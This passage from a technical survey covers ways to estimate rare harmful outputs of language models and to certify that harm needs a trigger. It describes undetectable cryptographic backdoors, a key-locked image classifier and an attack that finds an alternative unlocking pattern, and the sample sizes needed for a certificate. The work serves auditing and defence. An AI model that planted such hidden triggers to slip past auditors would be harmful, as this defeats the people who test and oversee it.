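Other methods keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often random sampling produces a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful queries harmfully when it always chose its most likely next token. But when they sampled 10,000 answers to each query, 74.0% of the queries got at least one harmful answer. They matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples by shifting the model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, then reweighting the results.

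They also had another model reword each query 25 times without trying to get around the safety training. For one query to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 × 10⁻¹², but the highest estimate among its rewordings was 0.0015. Although 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to confirm the first figure, the contrast suggests that a very low estimate for one prompt is weak evidence about similar prompts.

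Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of rarer events by fine-tuning a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for straying too far from the original. They tested models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters on events with known probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, such as a certain word appearing in the output. For events below 10⁻⁷ on the smaller model, 95% of the estimates were on average within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true probability, a factor of about 16. During training, they monitor how evenly the weights are spread across the samples. They warn that even weights don't certify the estimate, because the samples can still miss an important way for the event to occur, as in the example with r and s.

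Unlike these methods, which all need access to the model's internals, the method Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) present in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* needs only the model's answers. It uses a second language model to turn random numbers into prompts, and approaches the rare behavior in stages. With as few as 200 runs, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. So few runs are enough only because the prompt distribution is artificial and precisely defined. The results also depend on which second model generates the prompts, and Eshra and colleagues say the estimates don't show how common the behavior is in deployment.

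### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Someone who plants a backdoor can also make exceptions practically impossible to find. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved this in 2022 using digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, explain the construction and apply it to images. A signature checker runs alongside an ordinary classifier. It reads part of the input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, it changes the classifier's answer. Ngo and colleagues hid the message and signature in the least significant bits of the pixels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.29% when the signature was in the wrong place and 0.80% when it was valid.

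The theorem is that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no test that only queries the model and finishes in a practical amount of time can distinguish the backdoored version from the original. Suppose the original is never harmful without t, so the necessity claim is true of it, while the backdoored version is also harmful on signed inputs. An auditor limited to such tests who approves the original will almost certainly approve the backdoored version too. If the domain includes signed inputs, then, no such audit can both certify good models and reliably reject bad ones.

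A stronger version of the result covers auditors who can also read the weights and the training data. According to Ngo and colleagues, that version applies only to models trained with Random Fourier Features, a technique that is often irrelevant to modern systems. In the signature construction, someone with the model file could notice the signature checker. A verifier would still most likely run out of time, because any counterexample it returned would amount to a forged signature. This is one reason not to treat a timeout as reassurance.

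Sampling bounds still hold despite this result, because ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature by accident. The result also doesn't show that such a backdoor is impossible to remove. In Ngo and colleagues' version, a single wrong pixel prevents activation, so adding a little noise to every image would probably disable the backdoor even if nobody knew it was there. Wurm notes that his own result, which concerns the hardest possible networks, is independent of this one, which concerns deliberately constructed networks.

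### Building a model that needs a key

A developer can try to build a model so that a behavior needs a trigger, rather than checking afterward whether it does. Ngo and colleagues also use the signature checker for this. Their system returns the classifier's real answers only to users with a valid key. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 92.26% with the key and 9.91% without it, about the same as guessing. The necessity claim follows from the design and the difficulty of forging signatures, so nobody has to analyze the network. But the claim holds only while users can't access the model itself, because anyone with the file could remove the checker and use the classifier directly.

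In *Authority Backdoor*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to make stolen copies of a network useless by building a lock into the network itself. They train an image classifier on correctly labeled images that contain a small pattern derived from the owner's hardware, and on images without the pattern that have random wrong labels. The necessity claim is that the model classifies images accurately only when the pattern is present.

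Two standard methods for recovering triggers raised the accuracy of the locked CIFAR-10 model to only 31% and 35%. Those methods look for a pattern that sends every image to one class, which isn't how this lock works. The researchers then designed an attack for the lock itself, searching for any single pattern that would make the model's answers correct. It restored the accuracy completely:

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | With the owner's pattern | With no pattern | With the attacker's pattern |
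|---|---|---|---|
| Original lock | 94.13% | 6.02% | 94.26% |
| Lock trained with noise | 78.48% | 14.34% | 14.18% |

The attacker's pattern is an alternative trigger, like those that directed searches find in other backdoored classifiers. The paper's text gives a slightly lower recovered accuracy, 91.84%, but the necessity claim is false with either figure.

The second row shows the defense, which uses randomized smoothing. The model classifies many copies of an image with random noise added, and the most common answer wins. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has probability at least p_A, the answer can't change as long as the image changes by less than

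*R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)*

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all color values. With the σ of 0.9 used here and a p_A of 0.99, R is about 2.1.

This certificate covers small changes, up to size R, around one image at a time. It can't establish that the owner's pattern is necessary. The pattern has to change the model's answer from wrong to right, so on every image it unlocks, it must be a larger change than R, and the certificate doesn't rule out other patterns of that size. The paper also reports no values of R for its images and doesn't show that the attacker's pattern stays within R.

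The evidence that the improved lock works is therefore experimental. The attacker's pattern gave an accuracy of 14.18%, or 9.25% according to the paper's introduction, about the same as no pattern in both cases. But the paper describes this as the pattern that had defeated the original lock. If so, an attacker who ran a new search against the improved model might do better. The defense also lowered the owner's accuracy by almost 16 percentage points. On the harder TinyImageNet dataset, the same type of network was right only 18.52% of the time even with the owner's pattern, and 12.18% without it.

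The certificate also doesn't cover changes to the weights, which a thief with the file can make by retraining the model. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary images failed to unlock the model, but a thief could use many more.

### What a certificate for a language model would have to specify

Whichever method supports it, a certificate that a language model needs a trigger to cause harm has to answer the same five questions.

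| Part | What it should state |
|---|---|
| Domain | which prompts count, including their maximum length, earlier messages and results from tools; for a rate, also how the team sampled them |
| Harm | who or what judges the answers, how often that judge misses harm, and how the model samples its answers |
| Trigger family | a procedure that decides whether any given prompt contains the trigger |
| Error probability | the highest rate of exceptions allowed and the confidence in that limit; both are unnecessary for a proof |
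| Model version | the exact weights and numerical precision, plus any system prompt and filters |

How the model picks tokens and the numerical precision of its weights can both change the result. Angell and colleagues' queries show that a prompt can look harmless if the model always picks the most likely token but not if it samples, so the certificate must specify whether it limits the average rate of harmful answers or the rate for each prompt. Precision matters because developers often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, and the rounded model is a different function.

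To certify with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 answers to prompts without the trigger are harmful, a team would need to sample one answer to each of 2,995 randomly chosen prompts and find no harmful answers. If its judge misses a fifth of harmful answers, the number of prompts rises to 3,744, assuming the judge is equally likely to miss any harmful answer. A team that checks twenty such claims should expect about one to pass by luck if every true rate is exactly at the limit. If the model fails and the developer changes it, the team needs new prompts for the retest. Otherwise the developer can keep adjusting the model until it passes on the same prompts, and passing will no longer be evidence about any others.
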